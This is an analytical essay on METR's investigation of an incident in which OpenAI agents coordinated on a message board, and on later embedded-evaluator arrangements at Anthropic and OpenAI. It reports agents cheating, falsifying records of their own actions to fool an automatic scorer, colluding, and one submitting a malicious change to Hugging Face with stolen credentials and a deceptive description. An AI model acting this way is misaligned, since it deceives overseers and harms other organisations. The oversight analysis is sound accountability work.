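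OpenAI then searched more carefully for the same 15 messages and matched six of them to their authors. The first search had matched only three, so it had missed half of these. The sample is also very small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 48 per cent for three out of 15 (20 per cent), and from about 16 to 68 per cent for six out of 15 (40 per cent). Either result could have come from a set that contained a third of the activity.

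OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages at random and narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25 per cent of these to an agent in the 285 transcripts. Sampling error on 300 messages is only about five percentage points either way. OpenAI put the share at roughly 30 per cent after allowing for some matches the search had missed. On 12 August it sent this figure to the investigators and invited them to return.

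The company thus confirmed with a better sample that its own selection had left out most of the agents' activity. It could instead have disputed the investigators' result of three out of 15 as a fluke.

On the third visit, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages, this time on any subject, and traced them through the full set of transcripts. They told the AI model to search exhaustively and to try other methods when it failed. It found the exact command behind 93 of the messages and left one unexplained. For the other six, it found only an agent that had probably written the message or a script that posted it. In three of these six cases, the transcript ended before the agent posted the message, and in two, the agent's workspace had been reset to an earlier state, which wiped the record of its recent work.

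METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so it estimated that they recorded a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. A separate calculation, based on how often resets occurred and how much each erased, suggested that resets alone had removed the record of 3 to 4 per cent of it.

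These are good figures. The author was known for 99 of 100 messages, though the confidence interval for the true share reaches down to about 95 per cent. The command was known for 93 messages, with an interval of about 86 to 97 per cent. The investigators relied on an AI model to make the matches, and METR doesn't say how many a person checked.

### Whether OpenAI could have passed the check dishonestly

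By the third visit, OpenAI had repeated the check on a larger sample, so it knew exactly how the check worked. Volkswagen had known its emissions test equally well, but knowing this check was less useful to a dishonest company. To pass, OpenAI had to give the investigators what they wanted, the transcripts of the agents that had written the messages.

OpenAI could in principle have removed an embarrassing agent from both records, since it controlled them and had made the copy of the board on 20 July, before the investigators arrived. But the agents often addressed one another by name, and at least 24,000 messages on the board had a named sender or recipient. Deleting an agent's own messages would have left other agents replying to missing messages. OpenAI also handed over the full board on the first visit, and the investigators only began to trace messages on the second, so it would have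 had to foresee that check to tamper with the board in advance. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that it tried.

A more realistic worry is that the evidence was merely incomplete. The agents had other ways to communicate, including other parts of the same server and outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the server. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but they did not examine it carefully. Their own scans suggested that the agents had sent few messages elsewhere. The check could not measure the share of messages sent elsewhere, because it started with messages on the board.

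The investigators also never had the whole copy of the server. They worked on the 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' customary two letters, which left out about 18.8 million others. An investigator and an OpenAI researcher looked through the remaining entries together and concluded that they were not deliberate messages, although most seemed related to cheating. An employee of the company being audited therefore took part in the search, though there was probably no quicker way to make sense of the data.

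OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators had little else to go on. They noticed no sign of redaction, but a message board can only reveal that a transcript is missing, not that a sentence was cut from an agent's reasoning.

### What the fuller data changed

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. For instance, they had seen the term "PHASEONE" many times and had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they discovered that it was a name, usually for an agent that had inherited the work of the board's founder and directed much of the effort to cheat. While it was active, that agent sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board.

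With nearly all the transcripts, the investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and see the agent's reasoning at the time. They could also follow a project from the first suggestion through several agents to its outcome. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from this last visit.

The most serious new finding was that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, and as far as they could tell, the falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. But the techniques affected the same transcripts that people would later read, and the first two drafts had relied on such transcripts without mentioning this.

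More time, a better-targeted search and a higher limit on the use of OpenAI's models probably contributed as much to this discovery as the larger dataset did. If 7 per cent of the original 285 transcripts were also affected, the investigators already had about 20 of them on the second visit, but their search for deception failed to pick up this kind of falsification. On the third visit, they found some examples while following up an earlier result and designed a search specifically for them. The higher limit let them process transcripts ten times faster, which makes it much easier to run a new search over all of them late in a visit.

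Readers therefore can't use the log to isolate the effect of completeness, because three things improved together and the investigators also understood the incident better with each visit. The log does show that investigators got a materially different picture from six days with nearly everything than from two days with a selected sample.

The count of 96 is also a minimum, because the investigators know that the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. Missed cases matter most where the searches found little or nothing. For example, the investigators found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting its earlier history, and only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. METR says it cannot rule out exceptions to either finding.

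### Reading the evidence with the company's own model

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read extracts and checked what they could, but they often had to rely on the agents' findings without verifying them. They ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts and had little or no time to study the results of three.

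GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, supplying about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

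The investigators did not catch the model in an outright lie, but doubted they would have noticed one. They did catch honest mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Some critics thought it unacceptable to let a model investigate an incident it had been involved in. Their objection is a good one, although the investigators could not have covered the material by hand. They say that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. The investigators could have reduced the risk by giving a sample of transcripts to a model from another company and comparing the answers. METR doesn't say whether OpenAI would have allowed this. Sending the transcripts to a competitor would have raised secrecy problems, but a model with published weights could have run on OpenAI's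 own machines.

This problem would remain even if OpenAI had seen none of the investigators' questions, because it comes from having to use the audited company's tools. A company could in theory supply a model that assesses related models slightly too leniently, without anyone there intending it.

### What OpenAI could see

METR doesn't say whether OpenAI logged or read the investigators' queries. The circumstances suggest that it could have, but they don't show that anyone there read the queries. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and sent their prompts to its models. They also wrote part of the first draft there, and OpenAI forwarded the document to their outside accounts the next morning. At the start, the model's automatic filters against hacking requests interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off, so the company's software was screening at least some of the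 traffic.

The investigators wrote separate instructions for each kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, attempts to delete messages, or thoughts of warning a human, so anyone reading a log of their prompts could have seen what they were looking for.

OpenAI hardly needed a log to know what the investigators had found, what they doubted and what they planned to do next. They interviewed its researchers, asked its staff for particular datasets and sent it two written proposals for further data. They also sent it six drafts between 1 and 21 August, four of them before the final visit.

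An observer effect clearly made the audit much better in one respect. OpenAI saw from a draft that the investigators considered their data incomplete, measured the gap itself and then supplied most of what was missing. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. A published report stating that the investigators had seen 30 per cent of the relevant activity would have been embarrassing, and the company had a reason to prevent that only because it saw a draft before the report was final.

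Staff also influenced where the investigators looked. OpenAI's researchers pointed out transcripts they considered important, and the investigators included some of these in an early search for deception. They also included transcripts chosen at random, an easy precaution against seeing only what the company had already noticed.

The investigators' account can't show whether being watched made them avoid any question. They asked bold questions about deception, tampering and attacks on other organisations, but all of these concerned the conduct of AI agents. The questions that would have been most awkward for people at OpenAI, such as who should have noticed the message board and when, were outside the agreed scope. The investigators had less reason to soften a search when they were studying software and the employees beside them were curious about it too.

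### What OpenAI could cut

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. This power was very broad because almost everything the investigators had learned was non-public.

OpenAI's restrictions on the public report mostly concerned technical details. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, some background on how the research model was trained and used, and details of the resets that interrupted the agents' work. The investigators warn that they may have rounded the numbers in one graph in a way they deliberately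 do not describe.

Paraphrases are harder to check than excerpts, and a reader needs an agent's exact words to judge whether it meant to deceive somebody. But the reader can see where nearly all the cuts are, because the investigators negotiated wording with OpenAI to mark them.

The investigators also had a way to signal cuts that they and OpenAI could not agree how to describe. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it, the investigators could have left this statement out, and readers would have known that something was missing without learning what it was. This works only if the company can't edit the statement. The initial agreement on describing the terms presumably protected it, though METR doesn't spell this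 out. It also depends on the investigators' judgement of what is important, which any pressure they were under could have affected.

METR had worked under tighter terms in an earlier review of OpenAI's experiments on its open model gpt-oss-120b. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval (METR, 2025). The power to cut confidential facts is narrower than the power to approve the whole text, because it doesn't by itself let the company veto a conclusion.

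Besides its redactions, OpenAI gave general feedback in 2026, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They don't give the reason for each change. Some changes probably corrected errors, since OpenAI's staff understood the systems better than three visitors could. An outsider can't tell those corrections from changes that only softened the wording, and would need to compare the draft of 7 August with the final text to try.

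OpenAI read every draft of the investigators' report and drew on their work for its own account of the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before both came out on 26 August, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

### The footnote about future access

In the report's fifth footnote, the investigators say that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from volunteering information about such incidents. They say they were "consciously aware" that the report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

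Auditors rarely have an incentive to admit that some of their wording favoured the company they investigated, so the admission makes the rest of the report more believable. But it is hard to use, because the reader doesn't learn which wording was affected or by how much. It seems fair to take the report's factual claims at face value and to treat its tone as slightly friendlier than the investigators would otherwise have chosen. The warm remarks about OpenAI's openness, for example, may be entirely sincere, but a group that wanted to be invited back would also write them.

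The concern was partly about outside investigators' access in general, as well as METR's own. An investigator who never wanted to return to OpenAI might still worry that a harsh report would persuade other companies to keep future incidents secret. Greenblatt's position illustrates the difference between the two. Redwood has said it mostly doesn't depend on official relationships with developers, but Greenblatt was working under contract to METR for this inquiry, and the footnote makes no exception for him.

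This pressure is separate from observation. The footnote covers only the writing of the report and leaves open whether the investigators chose their queries with the company's feelings in mind.

### Whether it was independent

Some critics refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI had set the dates, controlled the data, and could decide what to redact and whether the investigators ever came back. They argued that the company gained public credit for an outside inquiry without submitting to one. They wanted something closer to an air crash investigation, in which the investigators don't need the airline's permission.

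Nearly all the facts behind this criticism come from the investigators themselves, so they are not in dispute. The critics and the investigators disagree about how much the word "independent" should imply. The investigators took no fee, formed their own conclusions and published findings unfavourable to OpenAI, including that about 700 of its agents had attacked another firm. The arithmetic of clean and adverse reports suggests that OpenAI's influence does little to weaken those findings, some of which it had helped to check. Its influence matters more for the questions that nobody asked and for the findings that nothing was wrong.

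Another criticism was that the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that the cooperation had begun before the period they could examine. The argument was that, without the early transcripts, they could not explain why the agents had started working together, and that lending their names to the inquiry helped OpenAI look open. The investigators' side replied that root causes had been out of scope from the beginning and that the report said so.

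That reply answers the charge of misleading readers, but only partly answers the charge of lending respectability. Resigning would have put pressure on OpenAI, which had already announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour. But it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, and people would probably not have learned that agents had tampered with their own records. The case for resigning might have been stronger after the second visit, when the investigators had 285 selected transcripts and OpenAI had decided against assembling the rest. At that stage they had agreed to publish with a warning. Their report ended up much better because OpenAI changed its mind, which they had no power to make it do.

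## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders stay much longer than six days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and pledged to have independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

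Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months and can see at least some of its internal systems. A long stay could weaken the effect of being watched, because the company has thousands of queries to monitor instead of a few dozen, or strengthen it, because the evaluators get to know the people who may be watching and come to depend on their goodwill.

The companies first had to negotiate terms with the evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, a person familiar with them told Reuters.

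### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the company also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment (making models act as their developers intend).

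Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" for everyone else. This is close to what Buck called evidence-laundering and has the same weakness, since readers have to trust conclusions without necessarily seeing the evidence for them.

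Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification but also hides something an evaluator might want. Without customer data, she can't read the conversations in which a model harmed a user. If the company asks its lawyers to lead an internal inquiry, legal privilege could cover much of it. The rule on architecture is the most flexible. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to the assessment. An evaluator who asks for an exception has to explain why she needs it, which tells the company what she suspects.

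METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), drawing on the company's text, reported that METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The exact categories are less clear. UA.News lists customer data, privileged information and architecture among them, whereas CNA and Clubic describe these as limits on access, and they may well be both.

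Watching the evaluators is less useful to the company if the categories are fixed in advance. Anthropic might still learn early what the evaluators were counting, but it couldn't invent a new reason to cut the number from the report. Anthropic could still try to fit the number into an existing category, and METR could then tell readers that it disagreed.

The six evaluators also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work. This extends METR's existing practice. In a February post, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

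The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, which should reassure the company, since its evaluators have colleagues embedded at OpenAI. But colleagues are also most likely to notice when an auditor avoids an obvious question. Under this rule, only five other people at METR can notice, while Anthropic, which issued the laptops, may be able to see every search.

### The dispute over Accenture

Before Anthropic publicly named METR as an embedded evaluator, it had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years.

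Accenture already had a good deal of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had set up a joint business group, through which about 30,000 Accenture employees would learn to use Anthropic's model, Claude. They also planned to sell joint products to banks, hospitals and governments. iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude* reports that Amodei called Accenture's use of Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic's largest deployment ever.

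On the day of the evaluation announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking, among other things, that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this demand alongside the joint business group. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet the demand. Anthropic's own conditions, published a month later, are also a problem for Accenture, because they require that an evaluator own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consultancy can probably survive the loss of one client, but an adverse finding about Claude would damage a product that Accenture has built into its own work and sells to others.

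Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, citing the urgency of the work, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The partnership isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. This would spread Accenture's income across more companies but might not remove its conflict of interest, since it made a similar commercial deal with OpenAI in the same month.

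METR funds its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It can afford to because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August announcement. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

These conflicts would remain even if nobody at Anthropic could see Accenture's queries. Accenture's evaluators also have less access than METR's for now. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. It does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier have more access than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

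### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed a separate scope with each. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length, and the table draws mainly on those quotations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
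| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
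| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will publish some findings |

Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's, because its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and improve its training. The other three have substantive questions to investigate. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert control, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. If Apollo found any of these claims to be false, that would be an important adverse finding.

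However, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices, but at OpenAI it will study a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for such assessments.

OpenAI also has more control over who takes part in an assessment. In many cases it can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

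Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions are largely consistent with this. They include "researchers who can provide context" for Apollo and Transluce, while METR's list consists of versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records. Von Arx also said that no assessor could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The list of resources quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* ranges from source code to technical documentation and doesn't include Slack. OpenAI didn't dispute the point in its statement to NPR, as WXPR reported it.

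OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. They may get that access, but unlike most employees, they would need permission to message a colleague.

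The terms look better when compared with OpenAI's earlier ones. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish a post about GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times, OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

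Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because most unfavourable facts about an unreleased model are also confidential. Anthropic's fixed categories leave less room for dispute over the reason for a redaction.

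OpenAI also wants time to fix flaws before the public hears of them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that this was one of seven principles the company had drawn up for assessors. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that criminals can't exploit a flaw. Readers lose little from the delay if the report gives the dates of both the test and the fix.

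### Who can read the evaluators' queries

Both programmes probably count as supervised access, because the companies appear to control the equipment. Anthropic issued the laptops. OpenAI's protocols provide for "a secure, on-site environment", and in its summer pilot the two researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

CNA's report on Anthropic's terms and WXPR's report on OpenAI's don't mention logs of the evaluators' searches, prompts or messages. It is therefore unclear from these reports who could read any such logs, and whether a company may use them to prepare for the evaluators' findings as well as to catch leaks. Neither report suggests that anyone at either company has read an evaluator's queries.

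Evaluators who have access similar to employees' are probably monitored like employees too. A company that fears the theft of its models has good reason to log what its staff do, and also what visitors do, since they may later work for a competitor. Most employees can accept this because they aren't investigating the company. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a manager ignored a warning would be looking for evidence against the company on systems the company monitors.

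An evaluator would have much less reason to tone down her searches if she knew that only a security team could read the log of them. Anthropic and OpenAI could each publish which of their teams can read these logs without revealing a trade secret.

### How observation reaches the staff

Even if Apollo's evaluators had completely private laptops, OpenAI would still control much of their contact with its employees. Apollo may suggest names but can interview only authorised employees whom OpenAI has selected, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential matters through OpenAI.

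If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a problem therefore has to reveal herself to her employer before she can tell Apollo what the problem is. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but this is less useful when Apollo doesn't already know whom to ask for.

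Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an authorised engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for two days in August to save computing power. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records, which is safer for the engineer but works only if the records cover models and periods that Apollo may examine. Otherwise Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. OpenAI then knows that somebody talked, and if only four people knew about the monitor, it will soon identify her.

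OpenAI may decline to attest. Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

There is a good case for some rule of this kind, because employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes bear grudges, and a false claim in an official report is hard to take back. An attestation also means that the company vouches for the fact. But attestations served a different purpose in the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI attested to facts that the investigators wanted to use and couldn't check, such as the erasure of the early messages. Under Apollo's rule, the company can keep an employee's account out of the report by withholding an attestation.

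How much a reader can learn from a refusal depends on how often the company refuses. Suppose employees tell Apollo 20 things that it can't establish alone. Fourteen are true and harmless, four are true and damaging, and two are mistaken. If OpenAI attests to all the harmless ones and one of the damaging ones, it refuses five times, and three of those refusals conceal a real problem. The chance that a refusal conceals a problem is then 60 per cent, compared with a 20 per cent chance that a statement picked at random describes one. But if OpenAI also refuses ten of the harmless requests for secrecy, only three of its 15 refusals conceal a problem. That is 20 per cent again, so the reader learns nothing about that chance from a refusal. A report would be easier to interpret if it gave the number of requests as well as the number of refusals.

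Anthropic takes a more open approach with staff, encouraging them to treat the METR team as colleagues. Their conversations still aren't private, since people in an open office can see who is talking to the evaluators. An employee who writes to the evaluators through company systems may also assume that somebody keeps the messages. But she doesn't need to ask before talking to them, and nobody routinely has to vouch for her afterwards.

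### The three dismissals

OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to be careful, because before announcing the November programme the company had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the inquiry's outside evaluators.

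All three criticised the November terms, arguing that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted and that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already publicly promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

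These three had just lost their jobs and are not neutral witnesses, but they had seen an outside inquiry from the company's side, and much of what they said about the narrow access agrees with OpenAI's own description of it. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the three broke a reasonable rule about confidential information.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. An engineer who thinks her former colleagues were at fault could still decide that talking is risky if she is unsure what counts as inappropriate sharing. The list of authorised staff may help the people on it, because it amounts to permission to talk, but everyone else could take it as a warning. Similar caution may have kept Wikipedia readers away from articles on terrorism, although the engineer also knows the names of people who lost their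 jobs.

### Whether a long stay makes observation matter less

A large number of queries protects an evaluator from a casual reader of the log, but not from one with a reason to look. If six evaluators each make 50 queries a day for 80 working days, they leave a log of 24,000 queries. Someone who reads a random 1 in 100 has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a particular search. But an evaluator who suspects something usually searches for it more than once, and if she makes 30 searches on the subject, the reader has a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The company could also give the whole log to an AI model and ask what the evaluators seem to suspect, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used one to read transcripts.

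A broad remit hides an unusual query better than a large number of queries does. METR's remit at Anthropic includes risks, incidents and company practices, so searching for the minutes of a launch meeting is an ordinary part of its job. At OpenAI, Apollo has four published claims to assess, so the company already knows what most of Apollo's queries will be about, and an unusual one would stand out.

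Broad access also lets evaluators learn things without asking. Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators can observe models during training and follow decisions about how to build and deploy them. An evaluator who reads employees' discussion of an incident as it happens doesn't have to search for it later, and may notice a problem they hadn't thought to look for. The lack of Slack access at OpenAI matters because an assessor who can't read what employees write to one another has to ask them, and the company learns something from each question.

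Six people can't read everything, though. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access brings "employee-level volume", and that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up. Krell's firm sells security services, but the Hugging Face inquiry supports his point, since its investigators ran short of time with only one incident. Evaluators who have to leave most of the material unread can easily leave the awkward parts until last without quite deciding to.

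Being embedded in the company may strengthen that tendency. METR's investigators admitted that concern about future access had affected their judgement after only six days on OpenAI's premises. Evaluators who stay for months have more to lose and will also have made friends there. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank can't dismiss examiners whose questions it dislikes, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily.

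OpenAI's assessors have less time to grow close to its staff, but they have more immediate reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and METR still has to agree on the scope of its second assessment. Both may have to negotiate the next stage with OpenAI while writing their first reports on it.

Long and broad access probably helps most with questions about models. The evaluators have time to understand the systems, they can vary their tests, and few people at the company will take offence at a finding that a model behaves badly. Such access helps less with questions about people. An evaluator who has lunch with the launch manager every week is more likely than a visitor to hear that he overruled the safety team, but she may also find it harder to put that in a report.

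## Court-ordered inspection of source code and training data

American courts have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other in a process called discovery. That evidence is sometimes a trade secret, such as source code. Lawyers suing a company don't need its goodwill, but they don't want its lawyers to learn their strategy, and they may have to inspect the code on the company's computers.

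### Work product and Sporck v. Peil

A lawyer preparing for a lawsuit produces notes, drafts and interview summaries, which American law calls work product. In Hickman v. Taylor (1947), the US Supreme Court refused to let one side obtain the other's work product on demand. The Court feared that if opposing lawyers could get these materials so easily, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten".

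Under Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an opponent can obtain ordinary work product if it shows that it substantially needs the material and could not get the same information elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyer's opinions and theories about the case, known as opinion work product, and courts almost never order a lawyer to disclose them.

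In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), Judge James Hunter held for a federal appeals court that a list of documents can by itself be opinion work product. An investor had accused National Semiconductor and its president, Charles Sporck, of inflating the share price. The company handed over hundreds of thousands of documents, and the investor's lawyers copied more than 100,000. Before Sporck testified, his own lawyers showed him a folder of documents they had selected from these, and the investor's lawyers asked which ones it contained.

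The investor's lawyers had already received every document in the folder, so seeing it would show them only which documents Sporck's lawyers had selected. Two of the three judges thought this would reveal how his lawyers understood the case. Hunter added that a lawyer who expected to disclose such a selection might not sift the documents at all, or might not show them to the witness. He still allowed the investor's lawyers to ask Sporck about a particular event and then ask which documents had informed his answer, because they would then be finding the documents through their own questions.

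Judge Seitz dissented, arguing that nobody can infer from a document why a lawyer chose it, because she may have many reasons for showing it to a witness. His objection is fair when a document is long and covers many subjects, but a search query is much easier to interpret. Someone who learns that a lawyer searched a 60-page board report for "backdated invoices" knows far more about her suspicions than someone who learns only that she opened it.

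Courts still disagree about Sporck. In September 2011 a court in Illinois declined to apply it and one in Colorado applied it, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2011). Courts still use its reasoning, though. In December 2025 a federal court in Texas found that a list of everyone a party had interviewed could reveal much about its lawyers' thinking, according to McGuireWoods' *Lawyers’ Selection of Intrinsically Unprotected Material Can Deserve Work Product Protection*. Seitz had cited a 1980 ruling that reached the opposite conclusion about a list of interviewed employees. If the Texas court is right, Apollo reveals some of its thinking whenever it suggests an interviewee to OpenAI.

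McGuireWoods' *Court Applies a Key Sporck Doctrine Element* (2018) explains that the doctrine applies only when both sides have the same access to the underlying documents. This condition fits audits well because an AI company already has its own records and therefore loses no facts when an auditor keeps her selection of documents private.

But the work-product rule limits what one side can make the other disclose, and a company that owns the computer a lawyer uses for the inspection may be able to see her searches without demanding them. The rule also covers only material prepared for litigation, so most AI audits fall outside it.

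### Tremblay v. OpenAI

In 2024 two judges in the Northern District of California disagreed about whether lawyers' prompts to ChatGPT were opinion work product. Authors had accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize the books, along with its responses, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI wanted to see the rest of the authors' tests, arguing that they had offered only "cherry-picked results", as Bloomberg Law reported.

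Magistrate Judge Robert Illman sided with OpenAI in June and ordered the authors to hand over their account settings, a record of how they had tested ChatGPT, and the prompts and outputs that didn't support their claims. He reasoned that they had given up protection for these results by putting so many others in the complaint. The authors argued that OpenAI could run its own tests, but Illman thought OpenAI couldn't recreate theirs without the exact prompts and settings, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

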